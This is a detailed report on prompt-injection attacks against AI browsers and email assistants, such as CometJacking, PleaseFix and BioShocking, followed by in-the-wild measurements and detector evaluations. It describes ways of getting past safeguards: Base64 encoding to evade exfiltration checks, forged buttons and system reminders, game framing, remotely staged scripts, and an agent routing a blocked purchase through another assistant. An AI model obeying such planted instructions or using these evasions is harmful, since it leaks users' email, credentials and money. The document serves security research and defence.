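A link can start a conversation with Perplexity's assistant by including the question in the web address. LayerX found in 2025 that an attacker could use such a link to give commands to Comet, Perplexity's browser, and named the attack CometJacking. The victim only had to open the link, which could arrive by email or through a redirect from another site, and no web page had to contain anything malicious.

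The address also included a setting that normally controls where the assistant searches. When LayerX gave this setting an unrecognised value, the assistant searched its memory of the user instead of the web. That memory could include emails the assistant had helped write and meetings it had arranged. The command was for the assistant to collect this material, convert it to Base64 and run a short Python program that sent the result to the attacker's server. In LayerX's demonstrations, one link stole messages from a connected email account and another stole calendar invitations.

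Perplexity had a safeguard against sending sensitive data out directly, but the safeguard did not detect the data when it was encoded in Base64. The encoding's purpose is clearer here than in ShadowLeak, where Radware introduced Base64 along with several other changes. An outgoing check that decoded Base64 would have countered this disguise, but an attacker could have chosen another.

CometJacking, which LayerX reported to Perplexity on 27 August 2025, uses a link to send the user's email to an attacker. The attacker's words arrive as though the user had typed them, as in SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in Copilot the following year. Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable", which is hard to reconcile with the theft of a user's email.

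### A calendar invitation that opened local files

Zenity (2026) announced a family of attacks called PleaseFix on 3 March 2026. The name plays on ClickFix, a scam in which the attacker uses a fake error message to persuade a person to paste a harmful command into their computer. In PleaseFix, the attacker persuades an agent instead of a person.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes one attack on Comet in detail. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation to a job interview. Its description began with ordinary details, followed by many blank lines and then the attacker's instructions, which a person would have had to scroll down to find. Zenity calls the attack zero-click, but the user had to ask Comet to accept the meeting.

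Comet prepares a page for its model by giving each button and link an identifier. The researchers wrote text in the invitation's description that imitated a button with one of these identifiers, and the model treated it as a real control. They had also extracted Comet's system prompt and learned the format Comet uses for reminders to itself. They used that format to write false reminders that the normal accept button was broken and that accepting a meeting involved opening links and files.

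The fake button sent Comet to the attacker's website in the background, while the user's calendar stayed on the screen. On that site, a real button led to the computer's own files, which a browser can display much like web pages. Instructions in Hebrew presented the next steps as a treasure hunt and avoided words such as "password". The agent searched the folders, opened a file of dummy credentials and sent its contents to the attacker's server by adding them to a web address and opening it. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a shorter account for a general audience, reports that the whole attack took less than a minute.

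The parts of this composite attack served different purposes. The blank lines hid the instructions from the user. The fake button and reminders made the instructions look like part of the page and part of Comet's own prompt. The Hebrew and the game were meant to get past safeguards against injection. The researchers found that using a different language made this easier, but they published no comparison with the same attack in English.

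They refined the text by sending invitations from one test account to another and observing how Comet responded. A criminal could do the same and send the victim only the version that works. Zenity notes that this testing is noisy, which gives a vendor a chance to detect it.

Comet displayed a warning in one version of the attack, but only after the data had been exfiltrated. It displayed no warning when the attack ran entirely in the background.

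Perplexity classified the flaw as critical and changed Comet's code so that the agent could not open local files, regardless of the model's output, though the user still could. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. The rule in the code is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an injection, but it was difficult to get right. Perplexity released it on 23 January 2026, and within four days Zenity had reached the same files using a different address format. Zenity confirmed a second fix on 13 February. Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, describes another address format that also got through.

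Blocking access to local files also left other targets exposed. A related attack began with the same kind of invitation and made Comet use the victim's unlocked 1Password extension to take over the whole vault and lock the victim out.

### PleaseFix attacks on other browsers

Zenity later demonstrated attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. OpenAI had designed Atlas with some of these dangers in mind. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on Sahib's website, credits the browser with adopting several of Brave's recommendations.

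SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes two attacks on Atlas that Zenity disclosed in August 2026. In the first, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from a post on X. A comment in the thread led the agent to the attacker's page, where instructions directed it to WhatsApp's website. There, the agent read the user's contacts and sent them all a phishing message.

In the second attack, Atlas put goods in the victim's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so the agent asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order.

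The attack on Claude in Chrome began when the user asked for a summary of recent email, which included a message with hidden instructions. Claude in Chrome has a tool that runs JavaScript inside an open page. Safeguards should have stopped Claude from running openly malicious code, so the attacker stored the harmful part on an outside server, and Claude ran only a harmless-looking command that imported it. The imported code ran in the victim's logged-in session and copied the contents of the inbox. This resembles traditional cross-site scripting, except that the agent puts the script in the page. As with the encrypted text in the Grok attack, the safeguards did not examine the content in its harmful form.

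Zenity also used the attack to share the victim's entire Google Drive with an outsider. To take over the victim's Slack and X accounts, the attacker requested a login or password reset and had the agent watch Gmail for the verification codes. According to Zenity, the attack worked even in Claude's "ask before acting" mode.

Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative". OpenAI received the Atlas report in January and acknowledged it. SecurityWeek reported in August that both sets of flaws remained unpatched. It said Atlas has no easy fix because the product is meant to read web pages and act across logged-in sites.

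Other PleaseFix attacks used programs on the victim's computer. Developers often run databases and coding tools that they control through a browser page, and these tend to accept any request from the same machine. Comet opened such pages freely. Edge and Gemini in Chrome tried to block them, but Zenity quickly got around the restrictions. Through these tools, Comet and Gemini each gave the attacker control of the computer, and Edge corrupted a database.

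A single click by the user or the agent also let Zenity plant false entries in the browser's history. Agents later treated these entries as facts about the user. Gemini deleted live servers from the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository. The entries stay until the user clears the history, so the harmful action may happen long after the visit that caused it.

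The overview by Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, shows how far each attack can go but not how often it works. Measuring the success rate takes repeated trials, such as those in WASP, a benchmark of injections against web agents.

### BioShocking and the game with wrong answers

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported LayerX's BioShocking attack on 24 June. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle themed on the video game *BioShock*. The puzzle's correct answer to 2 + 2 was 5. The user asked the agent to solve the puzzle and win. The agent first answered 4, found that this was wrong, and adjusted to the game's rules.

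The next instruction on the page was to open another address, which looked like part of the game, and copy the text there. This address redirected to the victim's work repository on GitHub, where the text was a username and password. The agent copied them and gave them to the attacker while finishing the game. The attacker did not encode the instructions and disguised only where the link led.

The attack worked on all six products LayerX tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude in Chrome. It is both an injection, because the page's owner had no right to send the agent to the user's repository, and a jailbreak, because safety training is supposed to stop a model from leaking credentials.

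LayerX's explanation is that an agent that has accepted the rules of a fantasy stops applying its real-world safety rules. This is plausible and fits the success of Zenity's treasure hunt. But LayerX doesn't describe a control test in which the page asked for the same text without the wrong-answer puzzle. The agents might have copied the credentials anyway, because the user had asked them to win and this was the next step. The claim that an attacker can use the method to make an agent "execute any instruction they want" goes well beyond one test with a plaintext file.

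LayerX notified the six vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. It lists the problem as fixed in Atlas but doesn't describe what OpenAI changed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and Anthropic's patch failed. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied.

### Attacks by malicious extensions

Malicious browser extensions can also take control of an agent, and they don't need to plant anything in the content it reads. An extension can forge or replace the user's task, $T_u$, which He and colleagues' model assumes an attacker can't alter. In that model, an injection changes an observation, $O_t$, instead.

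Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has had two flaws of this kind. LayerX disclosed the first, ClaudeBleed, in May 2026. The extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, including scripts put there by other extensions, so another extension could send Claude any prompt. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks.

In July, the company Manifold Security showed that this was not enough. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that Anthropic's extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when it registers a click, without checking that the click came from a person. Another extension can forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' criticism that Anthropic had restricted which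 requests an outsider could make, but not who could make them.

The Hacker News (2026) limits the danger to extensions that can already run a script on claude.ai, which is more precise than Constantin's claim that any installed extension could exploit the flaw. By default, the user still has to approve the forged task, but it runs without a prompt if the "Act without asking" setting is on. The flaw was still in the version current in July, eight releases after the one Manifold first examined.

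BragJack, which Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed in September 2026, affected more products. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes how one malicious extension could intercept and redirect the browser's traffic to give the agent a complete set of instructions, a technique called "Prompt Forcing". The technique worked on the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, and on Claude in Chrome. In various demonstrations, the extension read local files, used the camera and microphone, and had the agent summarise the user's emails and send them out. Google and Microsoft have issued patches.

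An extension attack requires the victim to have a malicious extension installed, whereas Brave's attack on Comet required only a Reddit comment. But extension attacks are easier to fix, because a developer can make the agent's software verify who sent a command. The same check would not have stopped the Reddit attack, because the user did press the button and the page did come from Reddit.

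## How common are these attacks outside the laboratory?

Nearly all the attacks on commercial assistants and browsers described so far were demonstrations by researchers, who reported the flaws to the vendors. To learn what criminals and other strangers do, researchers have searched public web pages and real email for injected instructions. These searches count *attempts*. An attempt becomes a *hijack* if an agent follows the instruction, and a hijack causes a *loss* if it deprives someone of money, private data or a working system.

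Most of the evidence is about attempts, because anyone can find an instruction on a public page, but usually only someone with the agent's logs can tell whether the agent obeyed it. A victim may never connect a missing payment with a page the agent read.

### Eight pages in a million

The largest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), using the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched for 3,963 phrases, which included phrases from papers, blog posts and documented attacks, and variants with alternative wordings.

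Many pages contain phrases used in prompt injection only because they discuss the attacks, so two reviewers checked the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, labelling similar ones as a group. They found 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million.

Searches on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The extra cases add variety but can't be used to estimate the overall rate, because the researchers found them by searching for the phrases directly.

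Most of the injections are near-copies of one another, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another appears 1,463 times on only two hosts. There are therefore probably far fewer injection writers than injections.

Website operators had put about 78% of the injections on their own sites. Another 20% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and similar contributions from users. Attacks like the Reddit comment that hijacked Comet were therefore rare in this collection, but Common Crawl contains little social media, where one would expect to find them.

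About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers don't display, such as HTML comments, metadata and HTTP headers (information that a server sends ahead of the page). The researchers opened the remaining pages in a browser and found that styling hid many of the other injections, which brought the hidden share to 87%. Hidden injections aren't necessarily malicious. About half of all the injections were in headers, which are a natural place for a site's operator to leave a message for software.

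### Defence, mischief and theft

Khodayari and colleagues also labelled each injection by its apparent purpose. The shares below add up to more than 100% because an injection could have several labels.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of all 15,387 |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop AI systems from reusing text or personal information | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 20% |
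| Override the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The researchers class the second and third purposes as defensive. An example of the third is a line in a job advertisement telling any AI that writes an application to begin with a set phrase, so that the employer can spot AI-written applications. Because the labels overlap, the defensive share could be from 27% to 47%.

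They class disruption as offensive, but most of it looks more like mischief or a protest against scraping than crime. More than nine in ten of these injections are instructions to output garbage, such as random numbers or a word repeated endlessly. One contains an instruction to output random numbers, followed by a declaration that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property.

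The study has no category for crime, so the exact share of injections that were criminal is unknown. Only 157 injections contained a destructive command, such as one to delete files or a database. These and the 13 attempts at data theft make up about 1% of the total. Some of the promotional injections may also be fraudulent, but this group includes job candidates asking for a high rating and businesses asking for good reviews.

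### What a search for phrases misses

An instruction in Base64 or Unicode tag characters contains none of the 3,963 phrases until someone decodes it, so the search would miss most encoded instructions, including the one in the October 2026 invoices. It would also miss words in an image, most instructions in other languages, and instructions that read like ordinary office procedure. We can't tell from the study whether encoded instructions are a tiny fraction of all injections or outnumber the readable ones.

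The choice of search phrases also affects what the collection appears to show about technique. Many of the phrases were direct commands to abandon the current task, so the search was bound to find injections that use such commands. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections do so, and conclude that attackers rely on direct commands instead of subtle persuasion. But the search would have missed a persuasive request that contained none of the phrases.

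A website can also serve an injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, in which case Common Crawl's copy of the page would look clean. For these reasons, the researchers call their figures a lower bound on explicit injections in text.

### How models responded to real injections

To see whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones, each with a page that contained it. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and checked every output by hand.

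| Format given to the model | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML tags removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did worst, following 8% of the injections in plain text. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed 5 injections in 800 trials across all formats.

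The researchers think page structure helps a model recognise an injection. In HTML, the model can detect that an instruction is inside a comment or hidden element. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

The errors complicate this explanation. HTML and raw responses were often too long for a model to process, and a model that produces no summary can't follow an injection. But errors alone don't account for the difference. Leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, and the snapshots had a rate of 1.1% even though they caused few errors. Some injections may also not have reached the model in every format. Headers, for example, are only in the raw response.

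The closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25% of their trials and the small models in 5%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as an injection but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

These attacks hijacked summaries in a controlled test, not agents in use. The models had no tools for sending email or buying anything. Many of the injections asked only for nonsense, and if one of those succeeded, the user would have lost only a useful summary.

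A low success rate can still matter if agents read the same pages often. Of the pages that the researchers could find in a web archive from a year earlier, two thirds already contained an injection. If agents read such pages 10,000 times and obeyed 1% of the time, they would be hijacked 100 times. That 1% is an average, and a particular model will probably respond to a particular page in much the same way each time, so one page might hijack an agent on almost every visit and another never.

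### Google's 32% increase

For its April 2026 report *AI threats in the wild*, Google also searched Common Crawl. It looked for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on the page, and then had people review the results. The number of injections it classified as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also collects a somewhat different set of pages each time, which could explain part of the change, especially if the numbers are small. The figure is reasonable evidence that people were experimenting more, but it doesn't show how many sites were dangerous.

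Most of what Google found was not malicious. It included pranks, instructions to add useful context to a summary, attempts to promote a business, and requests for AI agents to stay away. One site tried to send AI visitors to a page that streams endless text, presumably to waste their resources.

The malicious category covered data theft and destruction. Google found only a few attempts at theft, and they were unsophisticated. It did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Some pages contained instructions for an agent to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these simple commands were unlikely to work and that most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking.

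### Scam pages found by security companies

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed. Its March 2026 report describes prompt injection on the web as "actively weaponized" and presents twelve cases from the company's monitoring, along with a scam advertisement that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025.

The advertisement is the clearest example of a composite attack on the web. Its page offered "military glasses" at a fake discount, and the attacker hid instructions in it for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. The attacker tried this 24 times on the one page, using invisible styling, look-alike letters, split words, several languages and repeated encoding. One script held the instruction in Base64 and decoded it only after the page had loaded, so a scanner that read the original source would not have found it in plain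 text.

These were mostly versions of the same message, and only one had to get through, so the approach resembles Huang's repeated attempts with different encodings more than a single message with many layers. The attacker had labelled the methods in the page's code with notes such as "Layer 1", which may mean that the page was partly a test. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like this fooled an advertisement checker in actual use.

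Several of the twelve cases involve money. Two sites told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another sought a donation through the payment company Stripe, and a third tried to make an agent buy running shoes. Unit 42 rates these as high severity, but it bases its ratings on what the page's author wanted, not on what any agent did. A command to delete a database gets the highest rating even if no agent with access to a database ever reads the page. A personal website at the low end of the scale asks AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Khodayari and colleagues include the same request among their published examples.

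Unit 42 also gives a rough indication of how often attackers disguise their wording. Social engineering, such as a claim of authority or a false security test, made up 85.2% of the methods it recorded for getting a model to comply. Breaking out of a data format made up 7.0%, and using several languages made up 2.1%. All other methods, including invisible characters and encoded instructions, made up less than 6%. This suggests that encoding is uncommon, but Unit 42 could count only what its systems had detected, and encoding is meant to prevent detection. Unit 42 also doesn't give the number of pages on which the percentages are based.

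Other companies have found criminal sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers first manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the pages, then used styling to hide the instructions from people. The article compares this to phishing aimed at an agent instead of a person.

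Forcepoint found ten more injections on websites, with aims that included fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys. Forcepoint and Google published their findings in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani says a browser assistant is "low-risk" if it can only summarise.

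These cases show that some criminals are trying to get money from agents, which the Common Crawl counts alone could not show. But a payment link on a malicious page is evidence only of an attempt. Proving a loss would require tracing a payment back to an agent that had read the page.

### A surge of invisible characters in email

Researchers can't search private email as they can the public web, so the figures come from companies that filter email. Microsoft's rule for finding hidden instructions looked for Unicode tag characters, and at first it kept flagging messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. After Microsoft excluded these, most of the remaining hits were harmless messages from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing or forwarding examples.

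The rule flagged about 21,000 messages on Sunday, 8 February 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The usual difference between weekends and working days does not fully explain the jump, because the numbers had been low all the previous week. Daily counts then stayed high on weekdays for about three months, peaking at 2.37 million. Someone who saw only the graph might conclude that prompt injection by email had increased more than sixtyfold overnight.

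Microsoft examined a sample of the messages and found words such as "funding" split to get past spam filters, but no hidden instructions. About 96% of the flagged messages came from finance-themed domains belonging to one phishing campaign, which offered loans and credit to businesses. The campaign was active before it adopted tag characters and continued after it largely dropped them in May.

The sample could have missed a few real injections among so many messages, but the surge itself is not evidence of attacks on AI agents. The trick probably didn't help the senders much to get past Microsoft's protections. Microsoft says it flagged over 99% of the messages with protections, such as checks on the sender's reputation, that did not depend on detecting tag characters.

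### Emails aimed at security scanners

When criminals do write text for an AI system to read, they usually seem to be targeting a security scanner rather than the recipient's assistant. Even if the scanner lets the email through, a person still has to fall for the scam.

Bertiger and Wescott, writing for Sublime in May 2026, say that the most common prompt injections the company sees in email are attempts to fool scanners. In one of their examples, a fake cloud storage warning contained the small print from a real Adidas newsletter, set in font size zero. Another email, disguised as a health insurance announcement, contained a long passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The attackers presumably hoped that enough innocent text would outweigh the suspicious parts.

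Both hidden passages were attempts to mislead a classifier with irrelevant text. Neither contained an instruction for the scanner, so they are not prompt injections under the definition used here. Bertiger and Wescott use the term more broadly. They say that widely reported kinds of injection, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions, make up less than 1% of what Sublime sees.

The choice of definition can therefore greatly change the apparent number of attacks. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* that Barracuda had found more than a million phishing emails that targeted AI-based email security with "text salting", the addition of extra text to confuse a filter. Counting all of these as prompt injections would give a huge total, even if hardly any of them contained an instruction.

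In June, Scholten and Filar described a phishing email that comes closer to a real injection. It linked to a fake shared document. Further down, after a long blank space, the email had a passage in small grey type that looked like technical information about the tabs open in Microsoft's Edge browser. The passage was written as if an AI assistant were describing how it used this information, and it ended with the assistant saying that it ignored any embedded instructions.

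Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted the scanner to adopt this passage as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. That is possible, but the passage contains no request for a harmless verdict. The attacker might instead have copied it by accident from an AI tool used to write the email. Scholten and Filar also suggest that the false browser data could have had another purpose, such as identifying the software behind the campaign.

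Sublime's system caught the emails in all three examples, and the company can't count the messages its scanner missed, so the examples don't show whether hidden text ever fools a scanner. Sublime also sells AI-based scanning, and its figures cover its own customers' email.

### Emails aimed at assistants

Attempts to manipulate the recipient's assistant date back to at least July 2025, when Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* described malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. On 7 October 2026, about two weeks before Sublime observed the invoice fraud, Barracuda reported a campaign aimed at both the recipient and the assistant.

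In the campaign Mascellino describes, the email looked like internal correspondence, with the same address as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain that filters were likely to trust. It included a password-protected attachment and the password. Many filters can't inspect a protected attachment, but the recipient could open it and expose the computer to malware or give away login details.

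The hidden instruction was a second way to get the recipient's attention. If the recipient ignored the email, an assistant that followed the instruction might describe the email as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary. The assistant would not need permission to send email or make payments, because the recipient would take the harmful action. Sewani's view that an agent limited to summaries is low-risk doesn't quite fit this case, since people may trust a warning from their own assistant more than one from a stranger.

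Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority task to the assistant's summary. The task was to change a supplier's payment details, which could have led an employee to send money to the attacker. Barracuda most often saw such instructions hidden with HTML comments, invisible styling, Base64 and zero-width characters, but it gave no figures for these methods.

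Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant repeated the attacker's claim, an employee changed a supplier's details or a company lost money. Sublime's October invoices likewise led to no confirmed hijack or payment. Two reports in one month may mean that criminals are shifting their attacks from scanners to assistants as more companies connect assistants to their email, or that security companies have started looking for these messages. Neither Barracuda nor Sublime has published the monthly counts that would settle the question.

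## Why are chained attacks hard to detect?

Sublime, Barracuda and Microsoft could count only the emails that their detectors flagged. A detector is any program that labels content or behaviour as a likely attack. The most common kind, and the kind that failed in EchoLeak, is an injection classifier, which reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an injected instruction.

In a chained attack, the evidence changes form along the way. In the October invoice fraud, for example, a string of invisible characters could have become a plain English instruction, then a tool call, and then an ordinary-looking email to accounts payable.

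### Where a detector can sit

| Position | What the detector examines | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw content | The email or page as it arrived | Rare characters, hidden elements, unfamiliar senders | The meaning of encoded text |
| Normalised content | The text after decoding and cleaning | Instructions that the attacker encoded | Whether the user wanted the action |
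| The model's input | The user's request, earlier tool results and the new text | An instruction that conflicts with the request | Whether the model will obey |
| The model's output | The answer, with its links and images | Private data in a web address | Data in an encoding it doesn't decode |
| Proposed tool call | The tool, the recipient and the other arguments | An action the user didn't ask for | False content in an action the user did ask for |

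*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes two other positions for detectors. Some detectors read the model's internal activity, which requires access to the model itself. Others read the log of the agent's actions, usually after it has acted.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is nearly true by definition. For example, even a perfect email filter cannot catch a malicious tool description. But most of the attacks described so far passed through several layers, and each layer was another opportunity to detect them.

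### When the scanner and the model read different text

A scanner may receive a string of unfamiliar characters where the agent's model reads "forward this invoice". The usual defence is normalisation. Microsoft recommends removing or converting invisible characters before any filter searches the text and before an AI assistant reads it. Normalisation handles whole classes of disguise at once, so the filter does not need a separate rule for every word an attacker might split or encode.

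A scanner that deletes all tag characters before checking an email will miss an order hidden in them. If the agent then receives the original email, it can still decode the order. To prevent this, either the scanner should decode the characters instead of deleting them, or the agent should receive the same cleaned copy that the scanner checked.

Cleaning also removes evidence, so a detector should record any rare characters first. Microsoft considers tag characters in an email a strong sign of abuse unless they are part of the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that carried the loan phishing Microsoft found, told Microsoft that its moderation system gives a message with invisible characters the same verdict as the plain version and treats heavy use of them as suspicious. However, the loan phishing showed that these characters don't identify the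 kind of abuse.

Classifiers can also learn to recognise familiar disguises. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on 405 injections that contained look-alike letters, zero-width characters or digits in place of letters. The three detectors that Shire and Kim trained caught 97 to 99% of these. The training data included the same kinds of disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch new ones.

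A web page creates a further mismatch, because one agent may read its text and another a screenshot. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve detectors on attacks against web agents. For malicious pop-ups, the best single text detector caught about 1% of the text samples, while GPT-4o caught 75% of the screenshots. For instructions in nearly transparent form fields, the best text detector caught all the text samples and GPT-4o caught 78% of the screenshots. Running both kinds of detector helps, but both mostly failed when the attacker altered an image too subtly for a person to notice.

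### When the same words can be harmless or harmful

Normalisation can't help when the scanner receives the correct text but not the user's instructions. A supplier's request to forward an invoice to accounts payable is harmless if the user has told the agent to process invoices, but not if the user asked only for a summary.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two of Meta's classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One version claimed authority for the request, for example by saying that company policy had already authorised the user's email assistant to reply. The other made an ordinary request, for example by saying that an automated reply would be fine.

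Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43, and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen suspicious email a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

This test is slightly unfair to the classifiers, since Meta didn't train them to judge claims of authority, and some such claims are true. But it shows the limits of reading the email alone, because whether the assistant should reply depended on the user's request, which the classifiers never received.

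Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose someone emails the agent to request a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the claim is true, the agent should process the refund, but an attacker can write exactly the same sentence. An agent that can't check the claim must either accept both emails or reject both.

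The argument seems right if the agent has "no way to check", but an agent could look up the approval in the company's own records or ask the user. The argument also doesn't show how often the two cases will be indistinguishable in practice. I read it more as a reason to look for evidence outside the message than as a proof that defence is hopeless.

The most accessible evidence is the user's own request. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, built a detector that combines a text classifier with checks for conflicts between the two, such as an email that asks for an action the user never mentioned. They scored it by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alerts that are real attacks) with recall $R$ (the share of attacks caught):

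$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

With the detector set to raise few false alarms, adding these checks increased F1 from 0.18 to 0.73 on BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. Average F1 across five collections rose only from 0.35 to 0.41. On a set of 1,272 attacks from NVIDIA covering 40 different tools, recall fell from 12% to 2%. The checks focus on requests to send email, which may be why they didn't help with other tools.

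### When the evidence is in several places

An agent might search a mailbox, open a payroll file and send an email. Each action could be normal work, so a theft is visible only in the sequence. Chu argues more generally that agents can cause harm by combining actions that are each authorised. The steps may also be weeks apart, because an agent can save a stranger's text to its memory and use it later.

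Attackers may also split the instruction itself. *Divide and Inject* found that agents can act on an instruction whose parts arrive in separate tool results. A detector that checks each result on its own may therefore never receive the whole instruction. Giarrusso and colleagues describe a similar problem with jailbreaks, where the user's intent may become explicit only late in a conversation.

A detector can read the whole sequence. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's DriftNet takes the user's contact list and a log of the agent's tool calls, their results, and the agent's stated reasoning. It classifies whether an attack succeeded and labels each step as normal, the point where the injection entered, an action that served the attacker, or an injection that the agent resisted. Without the contact list, forwarding a document to a stranger can look identical to forwarding it to a colleague.

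On a synthetic benchmark by the same researchers, DriftNet had an F1 of 0.98 and found the exact entry point in 98.7% of successful attacks. It raised no alarm on any of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection. Its advantage over a simpler detector trained on the same data was clearest on two kinds of attack. When the agent obeyed for one or two steps and then returned to the user's task, DriftNet caught 99% of the attacks and the simpler detector caught 11%. When the agent did some normal work between reading the injection and acting on it, DriftNet caught 93% and the simpler detector 17%.

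These figures probably overstate how well DriftNet would do on real logs. One generator produced all the data, and each run had between 3 and 11 steps. The researchers report that a simple lookup of the people and organisations in a run classifies 86% of runs correctly, so the data contains clues that a real attack might not. A detector that reads a log also can't stop an email the agent has already sent, although it can help someone work out what to undo.

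### LLMail-Inject and attackers who revise

Developers usually test a detector on a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can change an email that fails and send it again. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants could do the same. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts against a simulated email assistant, using 208,095 distinct emails.

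The contestants had to make the assistant send a specific word to a specific address, even though the user had asked only for information about the mailbox. There were four levels. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of the two or ten most recent emails, which always included the attacker's. In the other two, the user asked about a topic, and the attacker's email had to rank among the ten most relevant. In the fourth level, the contestants also had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it to the attacker.

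The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, with one of five defences:

- Microsoft's Prompt Shield, a text classifier.
- TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails to check whether its task has shifted.
- An LLM judge, meaning a language model that decides whether an email contains an injection.
- Spotlighting, which marks the emails as untrusted text and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in them. This aims to prevent an attack from working, not to detect it.
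- All of the above together.

Contestants knew in general terms how each defence worked. They could fail without penalty, and after every attempt they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a detector had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the tool with the right arguments.

Less than 1% of the roughly 371,000 attempts in the first phase succeeded. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and about 180,000 of those escaped detection. Only 7,200 of the undetected attempts led to a tool call, and 3,000 had both the right address and the right content.

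The assistant called the tool for 19% of the emails that a detector flagged but 4% of those that went undetected. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the changes that get an email past a detector also make it less likely to make the assistant call the tool. This is plausible, but the gap probably overstates the effect, because some contestants sent harmless emails to learn how the defences reacted.

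| Defence | Share of attacks detected, first phase | Share detected, second phase | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before first success | False alarms on 1,000 real emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 44% | 159 | 4–5.7% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 32% | 506 | 5% |
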